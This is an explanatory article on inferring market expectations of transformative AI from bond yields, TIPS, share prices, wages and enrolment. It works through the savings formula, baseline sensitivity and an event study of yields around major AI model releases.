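# Reading expectations of AI progress from interest rates, company valuations, wages and enrolment

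## What prices and career choices can say about future AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level, and the most useful ones give a probability for each date instead of a single year. Most timelines come from surveys of experts, forecasting platforms, or extending trends in computing power and test scores. Economists have also tried a less direct method, looking at what people do with their money and working lives. An investor who expects an economic upheaval within ten years has reason to hold different assets from one who does not. A student who expects software to do an accountant's work has reason to study something else. Prices, pay and enrolment figures reflect many such decisions, so a forecaster can try to infer the expectations behind them.

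Prices and career choices are worth examining because direct forecasts of AI progress disagree widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which answered in April and May, gave dates decades later for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that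 such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together those answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039.

Both groups have roughly the same kind of machine in mind, so definitions explain little of this gap. Timing may explain some of it, since the AI Futures group changed its forecast after new estimates of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Track records help only partly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters,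 who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Thirty-year bonds and four-year degrees are attractive as evidence of what people expect because people can lose a great deal by choosing wrongly, while survey respondents lose nothing if their answers turn out wrong.

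### Four signals and the people behind them

Real interest rates, meaning interest rates after subtracting expected inflation, reflect the expectations of the widest group of people. Households saving for retirement, pension funds, companies and governments all influence these rates by lending and borrowing. The US government sells thirty-year bonds, so the rates can reflect expectations decades ahead. If people expect transformative AI, real rates should rise, because people who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, and lower savings push rates up. Studies of transformative AI use the term to mean AI that changes living standards on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, for instance by raising yearly growth tenfold, or AI that causes human extinction.

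Shareholders set company valuations by deciding what to pay for a claim on future profits, and executives set spending by deciding how much to build. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said that shareholders wait an average of 10 or 20 years for the payments behind a share price. Furman (2026) calculated in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of US GDP, and Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection of $10.3 trillion over 2025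 to 2032.

Executives at AI companies can see unreleased models, so their spending could reflect information that outsiders lack. Sarma and colleagues treat it as an implicit forecast, though a weak one. The biggest spenders are often the firms that make the boldest claims about AI, so their spending does not independently confirm those claims. A firm may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, or because it has a lot of cash and few other investments that look as attractive.

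Wages depend on both employers and workers, who plan over different periods. An employer filling a post may need to think only a year or two ahead, because it can usually cut the post later. Someone entering an occupation has to think decades ahead, and may demand extra pay, called an obsolescence premium, to join one that looks likely to disappear. Expected automation can therefore lower wages if employers stop hiring, or raise them if workers stop entering the occupation.

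Enrolment reflects the choices of students, many of them about eighteen, who often have little information when they pick a subject that will take about four years to finish and may have to support them for forty. Nobody can profit from spotting their mistakes by betting against an overcrowded degree course, as a fund can with an overpriced share.

### Bonds, yields and share prices

A bond is a loan that its owner can sell. Suppose a US government bond, known as a Treasury, pays $1,000 in ten years and nothing before then. A buyer who pays $610 for it today earns 5.07% a year, which is the bond's yield. If keen savers bid the price up to $650, the yield falls to 4.40%, because buyers are paying more now for the same $1,000 later.

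Yields usually move in small steps, which traders count in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A fall from 5.07% to 4.97% is ten basis points. It would add about $6 to the price of the bond above.

A bond's nominal yield is its return in dollars, and its real yield is its return in purchasing power. Someone who earns 5% in a year when prices rise by 2% can buy about 3% more at the end of it. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a ten-year real yield of 2.91% on 2 December, against 5.07% for the ordinary ten-year Treasury. The gap of 2.16 points is roughly what investors want as compensation for inflation. Beliefs about AI and growth affect the real yield, and *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year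 rates between late February and late September 2026 appeared in TIPS yields.

A risk premium is the extra expected return that investors require for holding something risky. Suppose investors expect short-term interest rates to average 4.5% over the next ten years. They could lend for a few months at a time, or lend for the whole decade and risk being stuck at a lower rate if rates jump. If they want half a percentage point more for taking that risk, the ten-year yield will be 5%. If they become more nervous and want 0.8 points, it will be 5.3%, even though their forecast of short-term rates hasn't changed. Economists can't observe this premium directly, so they estimate it with models. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes the housing economist Tom Lawler's comparison of three such models. In all three, expected short-term rates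 explain much of the 2026 rise in yields, but the models differ on how much the premium contributed.

Shares add another unknown, because nobody knows what a company will pay out. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, its payments will grow at a yearly rate *g* for ever, and investors require a yearly return of *r*. The share is worth 5 / (*r* − *g*), or $100 if *r* is 8% and *g* is 3%. If expected growth rises to 4%, the share is worth $125. It is also worth $125 if expected growth stays at 3% and the required return falls to 7%. A 25% jump in price may therefore mean that investors expect higher profits, or only that they have become less fearful. This is why Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use government bonds. A Treasury's payments do not depend on how well any AI company does, so a change in its price points to a change in how investors value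 money at the dates when it pays.

### The chain from capability to price

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages in the arrival of advanced AI. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms build it into products and daily work. Later it begins to change productivity, jobs or national security on a scale that statisticians can measure. For AI progress to show up in prices, investors must also foresee the profit or growth and pay for it in advance. A very capable system can therefore leave no visible trace in prices if firms don't deploy it, if deployment doesn't produce profit or growth, or if investors don't foresee those gains.

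Deployment often lags behind capability. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They add that AI may not repeat this delay, since software spreads through the internet almost at once and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own adoption. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

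Deploying AI does not necessarily produce growth quickly, or profit for the firm that deploys it. Firms may have to pass the savings on to customers because of competition, and a faster worker may just wait longer for someone else's approval. Carollo and colleagues judge the effects on aggregate productivity to be small so far. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a productivity measure that excludes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07% over the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by roughly 2.5%.

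METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the longest software task a model can complete with 80% success, measured by the hours it would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute put this at 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

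Furman, a former White House economic adviser, estimated on 9 November that the data-centre boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman took the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy and added data-centre spending in excess of its 2015 to 2022 trend. That excess had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that about three-quarters of it goes on imports. The national accounts count imported chips as investment but then subtract them as imports, so about one of the 1.3 points drops out. Adding the stock-market boom, which makes shareholders readier to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that, in the first three quarters of 2025, AI investment added much less to American growth after subtracting imported hardware.

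Furman warns that this is one model and that it leaves out any gain in productivity from AI, the signs of which are "debatable and not large". The 0.3% figure measures demand from buying chips and building data centres, and it would be much the same if the AI they ran turned out to be useless. METR's figures measure what AI can do and how fast it is improving, but not what anyone earns from it.

Unlike GDP, prices can move before the intermediate links between AI progress and its economic effects exist. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as if from June 2028, described companies replacing white-collar staff until consumer spending collapsed. Shares fell around the time it spread. Whether the essay caused the fall is uncertain, but Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. Long-term prices can therefore reflect a belief about AI even when current productivity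 figures are weak. They would not show that belief if investors doubted that the later links would hold within the life of the asset.

Suppose, for illustration, that investors give a 90% chance that AI will be able to do most office work within ten years, a 50% chance that firms would then adopt it widely in that time, and a 40% chance that wide adoption would make growth explode. The chance of explosive growth is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. A forecaster who inferred that 18% from bond prices and took it for the chance that AI will be able to do most office work would understate investors' estimate by a factor of five.

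### Three questions to ask of each signal

To infer expectations from a price, a forecaster needs a model of how investors behave. The result is a market-implied belief, which is the expectation that would explain the price if the model were true. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March 2026 that the thirty-year real rate, then 2.75%, was the highest in 20 or 25 years. Halperin attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy, and said that technology firms borrowing to build data centres had probably contributed somewhat. Another economist could accept the same data and attribute more of the rise to AI. Measures also differ in whose beliefs they reflect, since bond prices give more weight to people who move more money, while enrolment counts each student once.

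Prices and career choices can reflect what people expect of AI without those expectations being well founded. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that low real interest rates could mean either that transformative AI was not close or that investors were wrong. The rate alone cannot show which. Halperin observes that people in San Francisco are staking tens of billions of dollars and their own careers on an imminent second Industrial Revolution, while bond investors as a group are not confidently pricing one in. Both groups have money at risk, so having something to lose does not by itself make a belief sound. A market reaction also does not show that the idea that triggered it is right. Halperin doubted that the economics of the Citrini essay were coherent, because someone has to receive the income from whatever the machines produce. Whether better-informed traders could correct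 a wrong price depends on the market.

**Is the belief about AI capability, or only about its economic effects?** Andrews and Farboodi distinguish belief in AI's transformative potential from belief in profit opportunities that may never bring lasting or widespread prosperity. A shareholder in a chip company needs to believe only in the profits. A student who avoids programming may expect AI to write all the code, or may just have heard that firms have stopped hiring juniors. Forecasts of capability and of economic effects can also differ by many years without contradicting each other. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, who could both be right.

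## Reading the level of real interest rates

People who expect AI to make them far richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so these expectations should raise real interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built a forecasting method on this idea in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released.

Long-term real rates were low at the time. The thirty-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%, and it had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Its buyers accepted a steady loss of purchasing power for half a century, which is hard to reconcile with expecting explosive growth or extinction well before 2071. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not see a high probability of either outcome within 30 to 50 years, and that they decisively rejected timelines of ten years or less.

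The argument assumes that the people who set bond prices expect to share in the gains. To the objection that only a small Silicon Valley elite might gain, Chow and colleagues replied that prices weight investors by wealth, so the elite's wish to spend early would dominate, and that 30% economy-wide growth could not happen without wide benefits. Their point about wealth holds only if the newly rich are also the people whose saving sets bond yields. If the newly rich mostly hold shares, rates can fall, as they do in the model behind Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Rates also end up lower in one scenario in BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), where automation reduces workers' income and therefore their spending.

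### The formula

In the standard mathematical form of the savings argument, a household decides whether to spend one more dollar today or lend it for a year at a real rate *r*, which returns *e*^*r* dollars. The household values each dollar next year less than a dollar today for three reasons. It is impatient, at a rate *d*. It may not be alive next year, because humanity faces a yearly extinction risk *h*. It may also be richer by then, so that an extra dollar matters less.

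Economists usually handle wealth by assuming that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to *C*^−*γ*, where *C* is consumption and *γ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. If *γ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. If *γ* is 2, doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter. A household that found lending better than spending would lend more, and one that found it worse would lend less, so at the market rate the two are worth the same:

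1 = *e*^*r* × *e*^−*d* × *e*^−*h* × E[(*C*₁/*C*₀)^−*γ*]

*C*₀ and *C*₁ are consumption this year and next, and E is the average over everything that might happen. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean *g* and standard deviation *σ*, that average equals *e*^(−*γg* + ½*γ*²*σ*²). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r* = *d* + *h* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*σ*²

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic paper that grew out of the January post, uses the same equation, with extinction risk counted as part of impatience.

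Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one percentage point to *r*. This holds only for risks that would kill everyone. A catastrophe that left people alive but poor would make their savings more valuable, so fear of one tends to lower safe interest rates.

The growth term can change the real rate the most. With *d* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and no uncertainty, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The increase depends heavily on *γ*, which economists usually put between 0.5 and 5. Across that range, 28 extra percentage points of growth would add 14 to 140 points to the real rate. Even a 14-point rise would stand out, because real rates in the data used by Chow and colleagues had never exceeded 5%.

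The last term is negative because people who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution. In ordinary times, with *γ* at 2 and *σ* at 2%, it lowers the rate by less than a tenth of a point. AI could make it much larger. If AI raised expected growth by one point, that would add 2 points to *r*. But if AI also raised *σ* from 2% to 10%, the last term would grow from 0.08 to 2 points and cancel almost the whole increase.

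A derivation by Andrews and Farboodi shows that uncertainty about the long-run growth rate itself lowers yields more on longer bonds. If investors' guesses about long-run growth have a standard deviation of one percentage point and *γ* is 2, this uncertainty lowers ten-year yields by 0.2 percentage points and thirty-year yields by 0.6.

### Testing the link between growth and rates

Many earlier studies found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues blame the way those studies measured real rates. Most governments have sold only bonds that aren't linked to inflation, so researchers had to subtract expected inflation from the nominal yield, and they usually estimated it by projecting past inflation forward. In September 2023 that method would have given expected inflation of 3.7% for the coming year in the United States, when professional forecasters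 expected 2.7%, so the estimated real rate would have been a percentage point too low.

Default risk caused further errors. One long historical series shows real rates jumping during the Napoleonic Wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect the jump reflects lenders' fear that governments would not repay. Some studies also used short-term rates. Central banks raise these to fight inflation, which slows growth, so over a year or two high real rates coincide with low growth, even if faster growth raises rates in the long run.

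Chow and colleagues instead used ten-year rates. They took yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain and twelve other countries. To cover more of the world, they also took yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted the ten-year inflation forecasts that Consensus Economics, a survey firm, collects from professional forecasters. This second dataset covered 89 countries over about 30 years. Where they could, they removed default risk using the price of insurance against government default. They then compared these real rates with the growth that forecasters expected over the same ten years.

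Real rates on inflation-linked bonds were 0.6 to 0.65 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. In the wider sample they were only about 0.2 points higher, perhaps because it is harder to remove the effects of inflation and default from emerging-market yields. Chow and colleagues put more weight on changes over time, because looking at changes removes any constant error in measuring a country's rate. When forecasters raised expected growth by a point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by 0.53 on average.

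This is decent evidence that the mechanism exists but poor evidence of how strong it is. In the comparisons of changes, revisions to expected growth never explained more than a tenth of the variation in real rates. The paper's abstract claims that growth expectations cause higher rates, but the November 2023 version had an unfinished section where it meant to establish causation by using patent announcements as unexpected good news about growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version as finding that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected growth and the growth that followed. Applying the average effect to 30% growth would add about 15 percentage points to the real rate, but no country in the data has grown at close to that pace.

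Nobody can run the same test for extinction, because there is no record of how the risk has changed. Chow and colleagues instead rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learnt early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect shorter lives. Neither shows how far interest rates would move if everyone came to expect a shorter life at once.

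### Turning a yield into a probability

Andrews and Farboodi show that, in the standard model, one cannot tell from bond prices whether investors expect extinction or extreme abundance. After extinction nobody can spend the payoff, and in a world of near-unlimited wealth an extra thousand dollars adds almost nothing to anyone's life. A forecaster can therefore treat both as a date after which the bond is worthless to its owner, and ask how likely investors think it is that this date will come before the bond matures.

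Let *b* be the baseline, meaning the yield the bond would have if nobody expected transformative AI. A bond that pays $1 in *T* years would then cost *e*^−*bT*. If investors see a probability *p* that the payoff will be worthless by then, they will pay only (1 − *p*) times as much. The new yield *y* satisfies *e*^−*yT* = (1 − *p*)*e*^−*bT*, which rearranges to

*y* = *b* − ln(1 − *p*)/*T*

If a thirty-year bond has a baseline yield of 2%, a 20% chance of transformative AI within its life adds 0.74 points, for a yield of about 2.7%. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points, for about 4.3%. On a ten-year bond with the same baseline, a 50% chance would add 6.9 points and bring the yield to 8.9%, because the owner has only ten years of interest to make up for the same risk. The added yield is roughly the average yearly chance of arrival, so it corresponds to *h* in the formula for *r*.

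Running the calculation backwards gives the probability implied by a yield:

*p* = 1 − *e*^(−(*y* − *b*)*T*)

On 2 December 2026 the ten-year real yield was 2.91%. If the baseline is 1%, the extra 1.91 points imply a 17% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036, and if it is 2%, the extra 0.91 points imply a 9% chance. The Federal Reserve publishes yields on 5-, 10-, 20- and 30-year inflation-indexed bonds, so anyone can repeat the calculation as rates move.

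The formula treats the payoff as worthless from the moment AI arrives. That is correct for extinction, but if AI speeds up growth instead, people take time to get rich. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% a year during the life of a ten-year bond, and *γ* is 1. The yield rises by 1.9 percentage points if the jump would come after two years, which leaves eight years of faster growth, and by 1.5 points if it would come after five.

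If growth jumped only a year before the bond matured, people would be 27% richer at maturity than they would otherwise have been. An extra dollar would still be worth nearly four-fifths as much, and the yield would rise by only 0.4 points. The same jump a year before a thirty-year bond matured would add about 0.15 points to its yield. Growth that took off after a bond matured would leave its yield unchanged. The 17% and 9% figures are therefore chances of extinction, or of a boom early enough in the decade to have made people much richer by 2036. Investors who expected the boom to begin in 2036 would pay almost the same price as investors who expected no boom.

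### How far the answer rests on the baseline

The table gives the formula's results for the current ten-year yield and the two thirty-year yields that Halperin and co-authors have discussed. "None" means the baseline is above the yield, so no part of the yield is left to attribute to AI.

| Baseline | Ten-year yield of 2.91% (December 2026) | Thirty-year yield of 1.6% (end of 2022) | Thirty-year yield of 2.75% (March 2026) |
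|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 17% | 16% | 41% |
| 1.5% | 13% | 3% | 31% |
| 2.0% | 9% | None | 20% |
| 2.5% | 4% | None | 7% |
| 3.0% | None | None | None |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the baseline shifts the implied probability by about one percentage point for the ten-year bond and by more than two for the thirty-year bond (last column). Longer bonds cover more of the future, but the baseline error also accumulates over more years.

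Nobody can observe the baseline, but one starting point for estimating it is the natural rate (*r**), the real short-term interest rate expected once temporary shocks to the economy have passed. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that the rate implied by the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular US poll, has risen from about 1.0% to 1.7%. With 1.7% as the baseline, the current ten-year yield implies an 11% chance.

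That implied chance is probably too high, because the natural rate is a short-term rate and leaves out the risk premium on a ten-year loan. Adding a premium of half a percentage point raises the baseline to 2.2% and lowers the implied chance to 7%, while a premium of 1.2 points lowers it to about zero.

The forecasters' 1.7% may also already include some belief in AI. Their median forecast of productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. If AI was part of the reason, subtracting a baseline of 1.7% removes some of the belief being measured. Going back to 1.0% makes the opposite mistake, since it credits AI with the whole rise from 1.0% to 1.7%. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of the natural rate have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, for reasons that are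 still unclear.

Theory does not give a precise baseline either. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1, the January 2023 post assumed ordinary growth of 2% and got a real rate of 3%, which is above today's ten-year yield. The November paper used growth of 1% per person and got 2%. Extra saving by people who cannot insure against losing their income would lower the baseline further, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

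The baseline matters much less when the probability is large and the horizon is short. Today's ten-year yield would be consistent with a 50% chance of transformative AI only if the baseline were about −4%, and no reasonable estimate is near that. Bond investors as a group therefore do not assign a 50% chance to explosive growth early in the next ten years, or to extinction at any point in that decade. They could still agree with the AI Futures Project that AI may be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, if they expected the economic effects to be slow or modest.

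### From 1.6% to 2.75%

By the same reasoning, the low yields of 2022 were informative about forecasts made at the time. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. The January 2023 post put her probabilities into a standard growth model, which gave real rates substantially higher than those in the market. The simpler formula used here leads to the same conclusion. Cotra's 2022 update gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. In that case, growth would have at least twelve years to compound before a thirty-year bond bought at the end of 2022 matured in 2052. That chance alone should have added more than 2 percentage points to the yield. Even with a baseline of zero, the yield would have been above 2%, but it was 1.6%.

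By March 2026 the thirty-year real yield was 2.75%. With a baseline of 2%, a mechanical reading of the change suggests that belief shifted from no chance to 20%. Halperin instead attributes the rise mainly to monetary policy. In Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, recorded in September 2025, he put the rise from the pandemic lows at two to three percentage points. He was sceptical that economic models could separate the causes of a rise that size, so he prefers to look only for giant changes.

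The period his conclusion covers has shortened as yields have risen. In 2023 he and his co-authors put it at 30 to 50 years. Speaking to the Mercatus Center in March 2026, he said that markets did not expect explosive growth in the next five or ten years, or maybe even the next twenty. He also said that growth of 5%, above the roughly 4% of the late 1990s, would be hard to detect from interest rates.

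The size of the effects supports him. Raising expected growth from 2% to 5% would add 3 points to real rates if *γ* is 1, and about 1.6 points at the average strength found in the cross-country data. If investors saw only a 50% chance of 5% growth, the effect would be around half as large. Rates have moved that much since 2020 for other reasons, so a boom faster than that of the late 1990s could be coming without a clear sign in real yields. But if investors expected 30% growth soon, it would show up under almost any assumptions.

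Small probabilities are just as hard to read from interest rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues in an appendix that if investors expected transformative AGI, interest rates would be high, companies that AI could replace would be cheap, and companies that own AI would be expensive. If investors expected AI to end badly, rates would also be high, and the prices of enjoyable goods might jump as people hurried to spend their money. The appendix concludes that investors think transformative AGI is unlikely. However, a 1% chance over twenty years would add only 0.05 percentage points to a twenty-year yield, and a 5% chance would add 0.26, both less than the disagreement over the baseline. Interest rates in 2023 were good evidence against a 50% chance by 2043, but they could not distinguish 1% from 5%, so the paper's estimate of less than 1% has to rest on other evidence.

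### Whether an extra dollar would lose its value

The method works only if extra money matters less to people once AI has made them rich. Decker questioned this in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Growth lets people buy more of the same things, but it also produces better things and new ones. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If AI made goods much better without making them more expensive, a dollar could buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then have a reason to save more, which would push interest rates down, so falling rates could be the sign that AGI was coming. Someone who expected AI to produce a cure for ageing in 2045 might save more now to be able to afford it.

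Chow and colleagues had already conceded part of this in their November 2023 paper. They cited the economist Philip Trammell's work showing that new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high however much people consume. In that case, they wrote, the prospect of beneficial AI would leave real rates unchanged, but the prospect of extinction would still raise them, since nobody would be left to enjoy the new goods. According to Andrews and Farboodi, an appendix to the 2026 version lists new goods among the cases in which yields could stay flat or fall while expected growth rises. It also lists consumers who do not look ahead and people who judge their consumption against everyone else's. For people who make that comparison, an extra dollar would be as valuable as before if growth raised all incomes equally.

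How much this weakens the method depends on how useful the new goods are. If consumption rises tenfold and *γ* is 1, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much. New goods would have to make each dollar more than ten times as useful to give people a reason to save more than they do now. If *γ* is 2, they would have to make it more than a hundred times as useful. Smaller improvements would only dampen the rise in rates, so a forecaster who ignored them would underestimate how likely investors think a good outcome is.

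## Testing whether AI news moves bond yields

Any probability inferred from the level of a yield depends on a baseline that nobody can observe. An event study avoids this problem by comparing yields shortly before and after a piece of news. The baseline hardly changes in a few weeks, so it cancels out. Inflation reports, wars and Federal Reserve meetings also move yields in those weeks, so economists average over many events, expecting unrelated news to raise yields around some and lower them around others.

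Andrews and Farboodi applied this method to AI in a paper first posted in July 2025. In the July 2026 version, long-term US yields fell around the releases of major AI models, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities. By the savings argument, news that brings explosive growth or extinction closer should raise yields, so both the direction and the size of the fall are surprising. How far to trust the result depends on several choices they made in designing the test.

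### Building the test

The test needs dates on which investors learnt something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi chose releases of new flagship models, because these give investors news about what the technology can do and are less tied to company finances than earnings announcements. They used releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models were most often near the top of Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. From the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, the four companies made 31 major releases on 30 dates, since GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

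Even release dates involve judgement. Christensen and Rudebusch reused most of the list but moved Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, citing Google's changelog. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, dated Grok 1.5 to late March 2024, seven weeks earlier than Andrews and Farboodi. One wrong date among 30 has little effect, but several could change a result that is barely significant.

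The next choice is how many days around each release to count. News often leaks early. METR, for instance, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. A window covering only release day and the day after would miss the reaction to anything investors had already heard or took weeks to work out.

Longer windows also let in more unrelated news. Suppose a yield moves about six basis points on a typical day for reasons other than AI. Random daily moves partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching about 33 basis points over the 31 trading days from 15 before a release to 15 after it. Averaging over 30 separate releases reduces that to about 6. The corresponding figure is nearly 9 for a 61-day window and about 2 for a three-day one. An average fall of ten basis points would therefore stand out moderately well in a 31-day window and hardly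 at all in a 61-day one, both of which Andrews and Farboodi used.

Overlap is the third problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. The change in yields on 17 November belongs to all three windows, and a simple average would count it three times. Andrews and Farboodi borrowed a solution from Björkegren, which is to estimate a separate effect *α*ⱼ for each distance *j* from a release. The 17th was three trading days after GPT-5.1, the day of Grok 4.1 and one day before Gemini 3 Pro, so with a 31-day window the change in yield that day is

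Δ*y* = *α*₃ + *α*₀ + *α*₋₁ + other news

A regression over all trading days finds the set of *α* values that fits best. Adding them up over the window gives the total effect of a typical release. This assumes that every release moves yields the same way and that the effects add together. If releases differ, each *α* mixes effects at several distances from a release. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this but think it is better than ignoring the overlap.

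The researcher must then estimate how often chance would produce a total this large. Textbook formulas for statistical significance are unreliable with 30 events, so Andrews and Farboodi drew random trading days as placebo releases, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year. They ran the regression on those dates and repeated the process 5,000 times. Suppose 97 of the 5,000 placebo sets gave a larger fall than the real dates. The p-value would be 2 × 98/5,001, or 0.039. The 98 includes the real set, and the count is doubled because an equally extreme rise would also have counted as a finding. This means that, if releases had no effect, results this extreme would occur about 4% of the time.

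Random dates are an imperfect comparison because companies do not release models at random. One release may prompt a rival to release its own model sooner, which produces clusters that random dates seldom contain. A second test keeps the real release dates and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves the clusters but breaks any link between releases and yields. The test assumes that yields behaved similarly throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi dropped every release after 7 July 2025, which left 22 dates.

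Finally, a researcher who tests many bonds may find a significant result by luck. The main results cover seven maturities of ordinary Treasuries and five of TIPS. If the twelve yields moved independently, there would be a 46% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05 even if AI news had no effect. They actually move closely together, so the true chance is smaller, but it is hard to work out directly. Andrews and Farboodi instead compared the largest change among all the bonds with the largest change in each placebo run, which gives one p-value for the whole group.

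### What happened around the 30 releases

Yields followed the placebo average until 10 to 15 trading days before a release, then fell, and were still lower six weeks after it. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, including when a single AI system will first pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median forecast of that date moved earlier around 17 releases, which Andrews and Farboodi treat as good news about the pace of AI, and later around the other 13. The table gives the p-values after correcting for testing many bonds.

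| Releases | Test | 31-day window | 61-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
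| All 30, ranked by size of forecast change | Rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 |

For all 30 releases, the fall is significant at the 5% level only with random dates and the shorter window. The paper's baseline was the 61-day window, and it justifies the shorter one partly on the grounds that most of the fall seems to happen inside it. Choosing a window after seeing where the movement lies makes a low p-value weaker evidence. Doubling the smaller p-value to allow for having tried two windows gives 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for the 17 with earlier forecasts, which is the strongest evidence in the paper.

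A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for another does not show that the groups differ. The last row of the table gives a more direct test, the rank correlation between how far the Metaculus forecast moved around each release and how far yields moved. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation is 0.61 in the shorter window, so yields tended to fall most around the releases that brought the forecast forward most. In the longer window it is 0.22, which could easily be chance.

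If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but the 13 disappointing releases did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. On this measure both groups were good news, the 13 less so. The explanation is plausible but rests on few observations, because the probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and barely moved afterwards.

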